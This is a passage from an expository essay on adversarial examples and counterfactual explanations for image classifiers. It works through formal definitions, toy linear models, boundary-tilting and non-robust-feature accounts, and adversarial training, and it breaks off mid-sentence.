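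By these definitions, neither class contains the other, because the closest alternative may be correctly classified and an adversarial example may not be the closest alternative. Most published counterfactual images are probably not counterfactuals in the strict sense, since few methods guarantee the smallest change. Freiesleben uses a looser term, contrastive explanation, for an alternative presented in contrast to the original in a way that people can understand. Under the L2 distance, the smile copy is a contrastive explanation but not a strict counterfactual, because the noise copy is closer.

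The definitions so far concern lists of numbers. Freiesleben calls a counterfactual a counterfactual explanation only when someone presents it in a form that a person can understand. The noise copy may well be the closest alternative to the portrait, but a viewer who sees the two side by side can't tell them apart. The question of meaning therefore comes up again when someone presents the counterfactual, and the definition doesn't say what makes a picture understandable.

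The true label may be unknown or hard to obtain, and attack algorithms do not check it. They stop when the model's predicted label changes, and Freiesleben concedes that with images they reach misclassification more or less by accident. For some decisions, there may be no true label to check. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions about an independent fact, such as which digit a picture shows, from decisions such as loans and bail, where the model's output determines the outcome.

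### Four cases

Pictures of digits and faces usually have a true label. If the classifier labels the original correctly, a change to the picture can have four outcomes.

| | The classifier keeps its label | The classifier changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| **The true label stays the same** | A slightly brighter copy of the portrait: both correctly unchanged | The noise copy: an adversarial example |
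| **The true label changes** | A 3 redrawn as a 5 that the classifier still calls a 3: an invariance-based adversarial example | The smile copy: a correct flip |

With more than two classes, an image in the bottom right cell can be misclassified. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the classifier calls it an 8, the true label and the predicted label have both changed, but the prediction is wrong. Such an image is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition if it lies within the budget.

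The usual formal definition of an adversarial example requires only that the label flips and that the change stays within the budget ε, so it does not separate the two cells on the right. It assumes, as Tramèr and colleagues spell out, that no change of that size alters the true label. An L-infinity budget slightly above 0.2 would include the smile copy, so a test with that budget would count "smiling" as a failure, although the woman in the copy is smiling.

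### When the classifier misses the change

The bottom left cell contains changes that people notice but the classifier does not respond to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named them in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They argued that a classifier can be not only too sensitive to changes that should not matter but also too insensitive to changes that should matter.

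To show this, they built a network that can run backwards, so that its full output determines the input picture exactly. Only part of that output, one score for each of 1,000 object classes, decides the label. The classifier makes no use of the rest. They then

1. ran two photographs, A and B, through the network,
2. combined the class scores of A with the unused numbers of B, and
3. ran the network backwards on the combination.

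The resulting picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as A. The network was about as accurate as some ordinary ones, with a top-choice error of 29.5%, against 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18, though ResNet50 reached 24.7%. A gradient search in place of the backward run gave similar though approximate results on ResNet152, a conventional network that cannot run backwards. The paper attributes the problem partly to the usual training loss, which gives a network no reason to use all the features that distinguish the classes once a few suffice.

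Each cell of the table describes a pair of pictures. Suppose people read a picture as a 3 but the classifier labels it a 5. If the picture was made from a clean 3, the classifier was too sensitive, because its label changed when the digit did not. If it was made from a clean 5, the classifier was too insensitive, because its label stayed the same when the digit became a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same misclassified image can therefore be of either type, depending on the starting picture.

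This is also why Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker could start from an 8 and present any digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. They tested the bounded version on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to look more like it. Forty people then labelled the results. A change succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

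When the program tried to alter as few pixels as possible, it succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits, changing an average of about 26 of their 784 pixels. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, it succeeded for 37. One of the researchers, editing digits by hand under the same budget, succeeded 88% of the time. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the algorithm from earlier work does not determine the new labels correctly, and uses labels from people instead. The automated method's modest success rates are consistent with this finding.

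The developers of one classifier had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within the 0.4 budget could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of the changes it covered had turned the digit into a different one.

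Such budgets are far larger than the 8/255 common for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task where training had produced strong robustness. Smaller budgets may not be safe for photographs, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and the dataset has labels for both "cat" and "shower curtain".

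Freiesleben's terms fit insensitive classifiers poorly. If a 3 is redrawn as a 5 and the classifier still calls it a 3, the image is misclassified, but it is not an alternative because the prediction has not changed. It is therefore neither an adversarial example nor a counterfactual, although it shows that the classifier does not use the strokes that turned the 3 into a 5.

### A classifier that reads the watermark

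Suppose all the horse photographs in a training set came from one agency, which prints its name in the bottom corner, and the classifier learned to label any image with that name "horse". Adding the name to a correctly classified photograph of a cow would then change the classifier's output to "horse".

The true label of the marked photograph is still "cow", so the photograph is a misclassified alternative, and it is an adversarial example if the perturbation budget is large enough to allow the added name. It is also a good explanation, because "With the agency's name in the corner, the classifier would have labelled this photograph 'horse'" is a true counterfactual that is easy to understand and shows an engineer what to fix. She can check it by removing the name from real horse photographs and seeing whether the classifier stops labelling them "horse".

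Whether the photograph falls within the budget depends on arbitrary details. If the name covers 40 by 20 pixels and changes every value there by 0.3, the L2 distance is 14.7 and the L-infinity distance is 0.3. The marked cow is therefore not adversarial under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It isn't a strict counterfactual under L2 either if noise can flip the label at a distance of about 1.5, as in the portrait. It is the closest alternative only if we measure distance by how many changes a person would list, which here is one.

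Freiesleben's criterion therefore separates the flips that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. It doesn't separate images that explain the classifier from images that don't, since the marked cow and the noise copy fall in the same cell. Those two differ because people can see and name the watermark, which is close to what Browne and Swift were asking for. Freiesleben would not object to the overlap, since he expects misclassified counterfactuals to be especially useful to people who want to find bugs or contest decisions.

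The same classifier also makes the opposite error. If we paint a cow over the horse in a marked photograph and leave the agency's name in place, the classifier still answers "horse". Both errors have the same cause, but an engineer learns more from seeing both pictures than from either alone, because the second shows that the animal doesn't affect the answer. MNIST may contain a milder version of such a cue. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well there, though presumably not in handwriting generally.

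Freiesleben suggests that a causal model might one day replace the true label in defining adversarial examples. An adversarial example would then be a small change to causally irrelevant features that flips the prediction. The watermark fits this definition well, since printing a name on a photograph does not affect which animal was photographed. But applying the definition requires knowing what causes what, and he doubts that causal models are suited to describing pixels.

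### Visibility, purpose and other recent definitions

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, openly depart from Freiesleben and define adversarial examples by the size of the change. Their method searches for counterfactuals while a classifier is training and uses the intermediate results as adversarial examples if every feature has changed by less than ε. They support this definition by citing Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial changes as imperceptible.

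This definition is practical because a computer can check the size of a change without anyone supplying a true label. But it assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true label the same, an assumption that Tramèr and colleagues found to fail on MNIST. An intermediate result also may not have changed the classifier's prediction, so some of these adversarial examples may be pictures that the classifier still gets right. Eight of the nine datasets in the paper contain no images, and it is hard to say what an imperceptible change to a feature such as age or debt would be.

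The table compares three of the definitions on the same images, without requiring the closest image. For the definition based on perturbation size, the assumed L-infinity budget is 8/255.

| Changed image | Adversarial for Freiesleben? | Adversarial for Altmeyer and colleagues? | Counterfactual for Yang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cow with the agency's name | Yes, with a large enough budget | No | Yes, if such photographs are likely enough |
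| Smile copy | No | No | Yes |

Altmeyer and colleagues also describe two properties of a good counterfactual that help explain the watermark example. A counterfactual is plausible if it fits the real data of the new class, and faithful if it fits what the model has learned about that class. The marked cow is arguably faithful but not plausible, since it fits what this classifier has learned about horses but doesn't look like a real horse. A method that requires plausible results would turn the cow into a horse instead, and so wouldn't reveal that adding the agency's name was enough to change the classification.

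According to *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), people make adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactual examples to understand it. Freiesleben had rejected defining the two by purpose because a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions. The marked cow would be the same image whether a tester or a fraudster had made it. A borrower may also want a counterfactual to cheat, and an engineer may use an attack to repair a model.

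*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise rather than meaningful changes. This claim covers only undefended models, so the same attack on a different model might produce a meaningful change.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines a counterfactual as the training example closest to the input, by L2 distance, whose label differs from the model's prediction for the input. The counterfactual is always realistic because it is not synthetic. But only its recorded label has to differ, so the model may still assign both images the same class. For photographs, the nearest such example would also differ from the input in almost every respect, and a viewer could not tell which difference mattered.

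According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), there is no single definition of a counterfactual. The paper lists formal properties that a method may have, such as always returning at least one explanation, and uses them to distinguish types of counterfactual. One property requires inputs with the same prediction to get the same explanation, which only makes sense for explanations of a whole class.

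Freiesleben's definition also doesn't say which alternative to present when several are equally close. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the closest-world explanation as a list of all the nearest alternatives, joined by "or". They contrast it with a second kind of explanation, a set of conditions on features that guarantees a changed prediction for more than one input. For the watermark classifier, such a condition would be that the agency's name is in the corner, whatever the rest of the photograph shows. A single cow photograph with the name added can only suggest that rule. To establish it, an engineer would have to add the name to many other photographs.

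## Why the smallest flipping change usually looks like noise

The search for the nearest image with another label returns the noise copy of the portrait because that copy is closer to the original than the smile copy is. It is less obvious why a classifier that works well on real photographs has a decision boundary so close to them, in a direction that means nothing to people. A classifier small enough to check by hand shows one way this can happen.

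### A classifier with one useful pixel

Suppose every real image has 10,001 pixels. Pixel 1 is +1 in images of class A and −1 in images of class B. The other 10,000 "idle" pixels are always 0. The classifier is linear with *b* = 0, and answers A if its score is positive. Training has given pixel 1 a weight of 1, while each idle pixel still has its initial weight of 0.1.

Training can't change the idle weights, because in a linear classifier the rate at which the loss changes with a weight is proportional to the pixel's value, and an idle pixel is always 0. Testing on real images doesn't reveal these weights either, because a weight of 0.1 times a pixel value of 0 adds nothing to the score, and the classifier gets every real image right.

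Take the class A image *x* = (1, 0, …, 0), which has a score of 1. The squared weights add up to 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 101, so by the formula for linear classifiers the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

*δ = −(1/101) · (1, 0.1, …, 0.1)*

The smallest flipping change has length 1/√101, or about 0.0995. It lowers pixel 1 by about 0.01 and each idle pixel by about 0.001, and the idle pixels account for 99% of the fall in the score. Changing only pixel 1 would require lowering it from 1 to 0, a change of length 1, about ten times as long.

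The smallest L2 change falls mostly on the idle pixels because there are so many of them. Each one barely affects the score, but the L2 norm squares the differences, so a change spread over 10,000 pixels has a much smaller norm than the same total change made to one pixel. The smallest L-infinity change is spread even more evenly, altering every pixel by 1/1001. The smallest L1 change alters only pixel 1, but using L1 doesn't help with photographs, where no single pixel determines the class.

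A random change of the same length typically alters the score by 0.01, a hundredth of what is needed, because hardly any of it points along the weights. Szegedy and colleagues also found that random noise is far less effective than chosen changes.

Since all the idle weights here are positive, the flip darkens the idle pixels evenly. A real network starts with weights of random sign. If we pick half the idle weights at random and set them to −0.1, the length of the flip stays the same, but some idle pixels brighten and others darken in no visible pattern, so the change looks like noise.

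With *n* idle pixels of weight ±*a*, the smallest change that flips the label has length 1/√(1 + *na*²). This is about 0.1 for 10,000 idle pixels with *a* = 0.1, but it rises to 0.71 if the number of idle pixels drops to 100 or *a* drops to 0.01. A tiny flipping change therefore needs both many idle pixels and fairly large idle weights.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

The data manifold is the small part of the space of all pixel arrays that contains realistic images. In the toy example, it lies along the axis of pixel 1, and changing any idle pixel moves the image in an off-manifold direction, away from realistic images.

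Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to the number of pixels, since many tiny changes add up to a large change in a linear score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the change stays the same size relative to the score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. The change needed to fool the classifier looked just as strong on the larger digits.

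They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier has weights close to zero on the left, and the nearest picture on its boundary has a grey right half, so people would also place it between the classes. Like the idle pixels in the toy, the left-half pixels carry no information about the class, but they vary, so a large weight on them would cause errors that training could correct.

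Tanay and Griffin concluded that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and so runs close to the data manifold. Such a tilt changes few labels on real data, and none if the data don't vary in that direction at all. In one of their calculations, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along a direction with a millionth of the variance of the other direction reclassifies 0.2% of the data.

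Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closest. The angle for the toy classifier is 84°, and the maximum is 90°. They distinguish tilts away from the centroid classifier that improve accuracy from tilts that do not, and attribute the second kind to too little regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without enough of it, a classifier uses directions in which the images vary little to fit chance patterns in its training set. The toy classifier's tilt does not improve accuracy either, but it was there before training began.

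### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the geometric account to deep networks. They describe training in two phases:

1. The boundary quickly moves close to the whole data manifold and clings to it.
2. It then slowly forms shallow dimples, which put each training image on the correct side.

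With large gradients at right angles to the manifold, the decision boundary can bend gently and still separate neighbouring images of different classes. These gradients also mean that a short step off the manifold changes the label. The step looks like noise because it is nearly at right angles to the direction of real images of the other class.

To test this, they approximated the data manifold with a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, then split ordinary adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. In the examples they show, the off-manifold part looked like noise and almost flipped the label by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores, but people could interpret it. When the attack aimed to turn an 8 into a 2, for example, that part opened the 8's two loops by darkening sections of them. Searches restricted to the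 manifold also found meaningful changes, but much farther from the original image.

In one experiment, the distance from CIFAR-10 test pictures to a ResNet50's decision boundary fell rapidly in the first few rounds of training and then stopped falling, as the clinging explanation predicts. But the distance was already quite small before training, so clinging can explain only part of the closeness.

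### A theorem about untrained weights

In the toy example, the weights responsible for the flip are left over from before training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi later proved that, under certain assumptions, the same thing happens in a simple neural network (*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, 2023).

- The training data lie exactly in a flat subspace through the origin. Of the *d* dimensions of the input space, ℓ are at right angles to it.
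- The network has one layer of *m* hidden units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0.
- The initial weights on the pixels are random, with variance 1/*d*. The weights from the hidden units to the score are fixed at ±1/√*m*, and training does not change them.
- Training uses ordinary gradient descent on a two-class problem.
- ℓ is at least 32(*m* − 1) · log(*m*²*d*), so there are far more idle directions than hidden units.

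As in the toy, the data have no component in the idle directions, so training leaves that part of each hidden unit's weights as it was. The theorem says that for any input *x* in the subspace, there is very probably a change at right angles to the subspace that flips the label and has a length of at most

*8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)*

where *N(x)* is the network's score and *k* counts the hidden units that are active for *x* and push the score towards the other class. The change has the same direction for every input, apart from its sign. If ℓ and *k* are fixed fractions of *d* and *m*, the bound grows only with the score, while the length of a typical image grows with √*d*.

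The theorem explains the mechanism better than it explains the size of the flipping changes seen in practice. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last assumption allows only about 200 hidden units. If a quarter of the units count towards *k* and nearly all directions are idle, the bound is about 45 times the score, while an image with values around 1 has a length of about 390. DeepFool's changes on GoogLeNet were 0.19% of the image's length. Melamed and her co-authors regard the assumption about ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

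They projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them, and attacked 200 of the digits. Starting with smaller first-layer weights moved the boundary further away in the idle directions, with almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions. This is direct evidence that leftover weights caused the boundary to be so close, though the projection had made the other directions exactly idle. They also proved that regularisation shrinks the leftover weights. If every training step in the toy model also removes 0.05% of each idle weight, the weights fall from 0.1 to 0.0007 after 10,000 steps. With pixel 1 still at weight 1, the smallest flip then has length 0.998, almost all of it in pixel 1.

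Real image collections vary at least slightly in almost every direction. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 hold 90% of the variance, and 216 hold 95%. The images still vary a little along the other dimensions, so training adjusts the weights there, and this small variation may well depend on the class.

### Noise that predicts the class

A second version of the toy has such a dependence. Every idle pixel is now 0.001 in class A and −0.001 in class B, and the classifier's weights are unchanged. An image of class A now scores 2, because the 10,000 faint pixels together contribute as much as pixel 1. The smallest flip has the same direction as before and is twice as long. It changes pixel 1 only from 1 to 0.98, but it changes each faint pixel from 0.001 to −0.00098, which is almost its value in class B.

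Nobody could tell by looking at the noise which of the two toy examples it came from, but in this one it contains the pattern of the other class. The pattern can be much harder to find than this. Even if the random variation in each faint pixel were ten times as large as the signal, the average of all 10,000 faint pixels would still give the correct class almost every time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, E for the average over the data and ρ and γ for positive numbers, a feature is

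- useful if *E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ*, so that it agrees with the label on average
- robust if *E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ*, where the minimum is over all changes *δ* within the budget, so that it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change.

A useful feature that is not robust is called a non-robust feature. In the second toy, with an L2 budget of 0.2, pixel 1 stays at 0.8 or more for class A, so it is robust. The weighted sum of the faint pixels is also useful, but it can fall from 1 to −1, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training favors features only for their usefulness, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust ones.

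### The relabelled dataset

To find out whether adversarial noise contains useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on noise whose labels contradicted the visible picture.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true class.
3. They changed the picture slightly so that the classifier gave it the target label.
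4. They relabelled the changed picture with the target class. To a person it now looked like a mislabelled copy of the original.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
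|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because everything a person can see in the training pictures points to a wrong class. If the rule labels every cat "bird", a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real cats birds and score close to zero. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the noise that also helps classify unaltered pictures.

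Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary classifier's features instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so vulnerability must depend partly on the data.

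### Replies and counter-examples

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out a weakness in the version with random labels. The visible features in that version do not predict the label at first, but each attack moves them slightly towards the target class, and a classifier can learn from this small correlation. Goh traced at least 23.5 percentage points of a classifier's 88% accuracy on one such dataset to this correlation. The fixed rule avoids the problem because the small shift can't outweigh visible features that point to the wrong class.

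The definition of a feature has a different weakness. In the first toy, the score is +1 or −1 on every real image, matching the label, and a change of length 0.2 can reverse it. The score therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though the idle pixels contain no information. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed features that mix informative and uninformative parts in this way. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted that the definition includes them, but replied that noise made from them could not have produced the 43.7%. In the first toy, the relabelled images have pixel 1 at about 0.99 with the label B and about −0.99 with the label A. A new classifier that starts with small weights would mostly learn to associate pixel 1 with the wrong labels, and would misclassify the real images.

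Noise of this kind exists for real classifiers too. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and then ten more from different random starting weights. He searched for changes that made the first network give the target label while the other ten kept the true one. He compared this noise with that of ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) by testing it on a freshly trained network and by repeating the relabelling experiment. In that experiment, he relabelled each picture as the next class, so a picture of class 3 got the label 4.

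| Budget and attack | Fools the first network | Fools a fresh network | After relabelling: accuracy on true labels | After relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity 8/255, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

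Nakkiran's noise fooled the first network almost as often as PGD's did, but it hardly affected a fresh network, and a new network trained on images containing it learned nothing useful from it. That network learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels, much as we would expect from the first toy.

In his second example, the noise doesn't predict the label. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier exists that no L-infinity change of up to 0.9 could fool. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was robust after one round of training, but once it had fitted them all, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost all test pictures. Here the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels rather than from leftover weights.

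Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so eliminating the others won't solve the problem. I think Nakkiran's results support this narrower claim, because the noise that PGD finds by default differs clearly from the noise he had to design.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a reply by Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier just copies the first one. Engstrom and his co-authors answered that it can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works between networks of different designs. They argued that copying features would support their own claim, because the new classifier would do poorly on the test pictures if those features did not generalise.

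Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment with geometry instead. They say the first network's boundary passes just below the cat pictures and just above the guacamole pictures, and the attack pushes every cat down through it and every guacamole up. A second network trained to separate the moved pictures by their new labels ends up with much the same boundary, so it labels the original pictures correctly. They add that this does not necessarily contradict the feature-based account. But Nakkiran's noise also pushes pictures through the first network's boundary, and the second network did not recover that boundary. The geometric account doesn't yet explain why some noise carries over to other networks, which Shamir and colleagues list as their main open problem.

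Leftover weights also make it hard to explain why noise made for one network fools another. In the first toy with random signs, a second classifier has its own random signs, so noise made for one typically changes the other's score by only about 0.01. PGD noise fooled a fresh network 52% or 82% of the time, so most of its effect must come from something that separately trained networks share, and the training data are the obvious candidate. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these pictures.

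### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly refine the two accounts without choosing between them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, and criticises the original theory for leaving out the bugs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about useful non-robust features to medical images, which matters because people may rely on explanations of a diagnosis.

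Other papers question purely geometric explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that leaving the data manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues also found them on the manifold. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that vulnerability depends on the number of input dimensions, but that key assumptions of the existing theories fail in practice. It concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough to explain the vulnerability.

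*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) is closer to the toy example. It attributes adversarial sensitivity to a residue in the fitted solution. The effect of this residue averages out over random test inputs, but an attacker can target it. The paper traces the residue to the geometry of a small sample rather than the training method, so better training alone might not remove it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes a third position, linking adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that robustly trained models drop non-robust features because an attack on even one of them raises the loss, and because these features interfere more with the others. This hypothesis is about small networks trained to reproduce their input,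 and it may not apply to large image classifiers.

### What the noise copy is evidence of

In both toy examples, the classifier would have answered B if the pixels had been different in this way, but this explains its decision only in the second. There the faint pixels supply half of the score on every real image, so the noise shows what the classifier uses, and the only problem is that people can't read it. An explanation that changed only pixel 1 would be easy to read, but it would leave out half of the classifier's evidence.

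In the first toy example, the idle weights have never affected a decision about a real image, so an engineer could set them to zero without changing any of those decisions. The noise is evidence of a defect left over from training. It may still be worth reporting because an attacker can exploit the defect, but it wouldn't help a customer understand why the classifier answered A.

Researchers can test whether the noise contains predictive features or comes from leftover starting weights, though this is easier for an attack method than for a single picture. The noise probably contains predictive features if it also fools networks trained from other starting weights and a new network can learn the true classes from it. If neither is true, and smaller starting weights or stronger regularisation make the noise disappear, leftover weights are the more likely cause. Many noise copies probably involve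 both. Nakkiran describes the gradient as having a component along the data manifold that resembles the target class and a random component off the manifold, and PGD follows both.

People may also be better at reading such images than the word "noise" suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* reports an experiment in which people had to choose the label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they chose correctly at a rate well above chance. This does not show that they could see the features the computer used, which the paper still describes as unrecognisable to people.

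Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. Methods that force an explanation to look sensible hide these features. For instance, a generator that makes only realistic images would show a visible change in pixel 1 for either toy classifier, so the viewer could not tell the two apart. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the training so that the classifier no longer depends on features people can't see. Robust training does this by penalising the weights on the idle and faint pixels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability (2019)* conjectures that it works by removing the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary.

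## Why robust classifiers have readable gradients

A robust classifier is trained to keep its prediction under any change to the image within a perturbation budget. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst version of each image within that budget. Engineers adopted it as a defence, but it also changes the input gradient, which usually looks like static in a plain classifier and often shows the object's edges and parts in a robust one. Researchers call these readable gradients "perceptually aligned".

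### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after an opponent has changed every training picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

*minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]*

The inner maximum picks the worst change δ for each picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights. For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The training loop is:

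1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. For each picture, run a few steps of projected gradient descent from a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the changed pictures fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The weights have moved, so the old changes are out of date.

With seven attack steps per picture, each weight update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one. Step 3 also assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

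For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Call the score the margin for images of class A, and minus the score the margin for class B, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The most harmful L2 change points straight against the weights and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. For the toy classifier with one useful pixel and 10,000 idle ones, the worst-case margin is therefore

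*w₁ − ε‖w‖*

where *w₁* is the weight of pixel 1. A non-zero idle weight makes ‖w‖ larger and contributes nothing else, so for any ε between 0 and 1 the best idle weights are exactly zero. The margin is then *w₁(1 − ε)*, which is positive. The input gradient involves pixel 1 alone, and the smallest flip lowers that pixel from 1 to 0, on the straight line towards the real images of class B. Its length is 1, compared with 0.0995 before.

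Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training can change the idle weights, because the attack in step 2 makes the idle pixels non-zero. With ε = 0.2, the worst change sets every idle pixel of a class A image to about −0.002, so the weight update can correct the idle weights.

Gradient descent approaches the best weights slowly, though. After two updates with a step size of 1, *w₁* has risen from 1 to 2.27, while each idle weight has fallen from 0.1 to 0.097. The smallest perturbation that flips the prediction now has length 0.227, which is outside the budget, so the loss is falling and later updates will be smaller. A real training run may well end with idle weights far from zero.

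In the version of the toy example with faint pixels of ±0.001, the best weights depend on the norm that limits the attack. Under an L2 budget, they are proportional to the class A image, so each faint pixel gets a thousandth of *w₁* instead of a tenth. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can move every pixel by the full ε, so the best weights on the faint pixels are zero once ε exceeds 0.001. With a smaller ε, the faint pixels are still useful, so they remain in the gradient.

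Giving up faint features lowers accuracy when the visible feature is imperfect. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a similar toy model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of many others is mostly noise, with a variance of 1 and an average of η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 noisy features and η = 0.03, their average alone gives the right class over 99% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift that average to favor the wrong class. Any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is therefore right on at most 19% of attacked ones. On real pictures, they found that adversarial training helped accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially on MNIST. With the full training sets, however, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell as the budget grew.

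### What the gradients look like

Tsipras and colleagues were also the first to report readable gradients in adversarially trained networks. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, only rescaling the values and clipping extremes. The plots for robust networks followed edges and other features that people would pick out, while those for standard networks looked like noise.

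They then ran projected gradient descent with much larger perturbation budgets than in training, to show which image changes most affect the classifier's output. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

| Dataset | L2 budget in training | L2 budget for the pictures | L-infinity budget in training | L-infinity budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
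| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 4/255 | 0.125 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

For robust networks, the changed pictures often looked like members of another class, while the same search on a plain network gave a noisy copy of the original. The large budget can't explain the difference, because both searches had it. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 budget of 40 allows an average change of about 26 brightness steps in every value, which is more than enough to draw a dog. Surprisingly, the gradients of a network trained to resist changes of length 1 still lead to sensible pictures at a distance of 40.

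Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into an image generator. For each dataset they trained one ResNet-50 against L2 attacks, with a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. To generate a picture of a class, they

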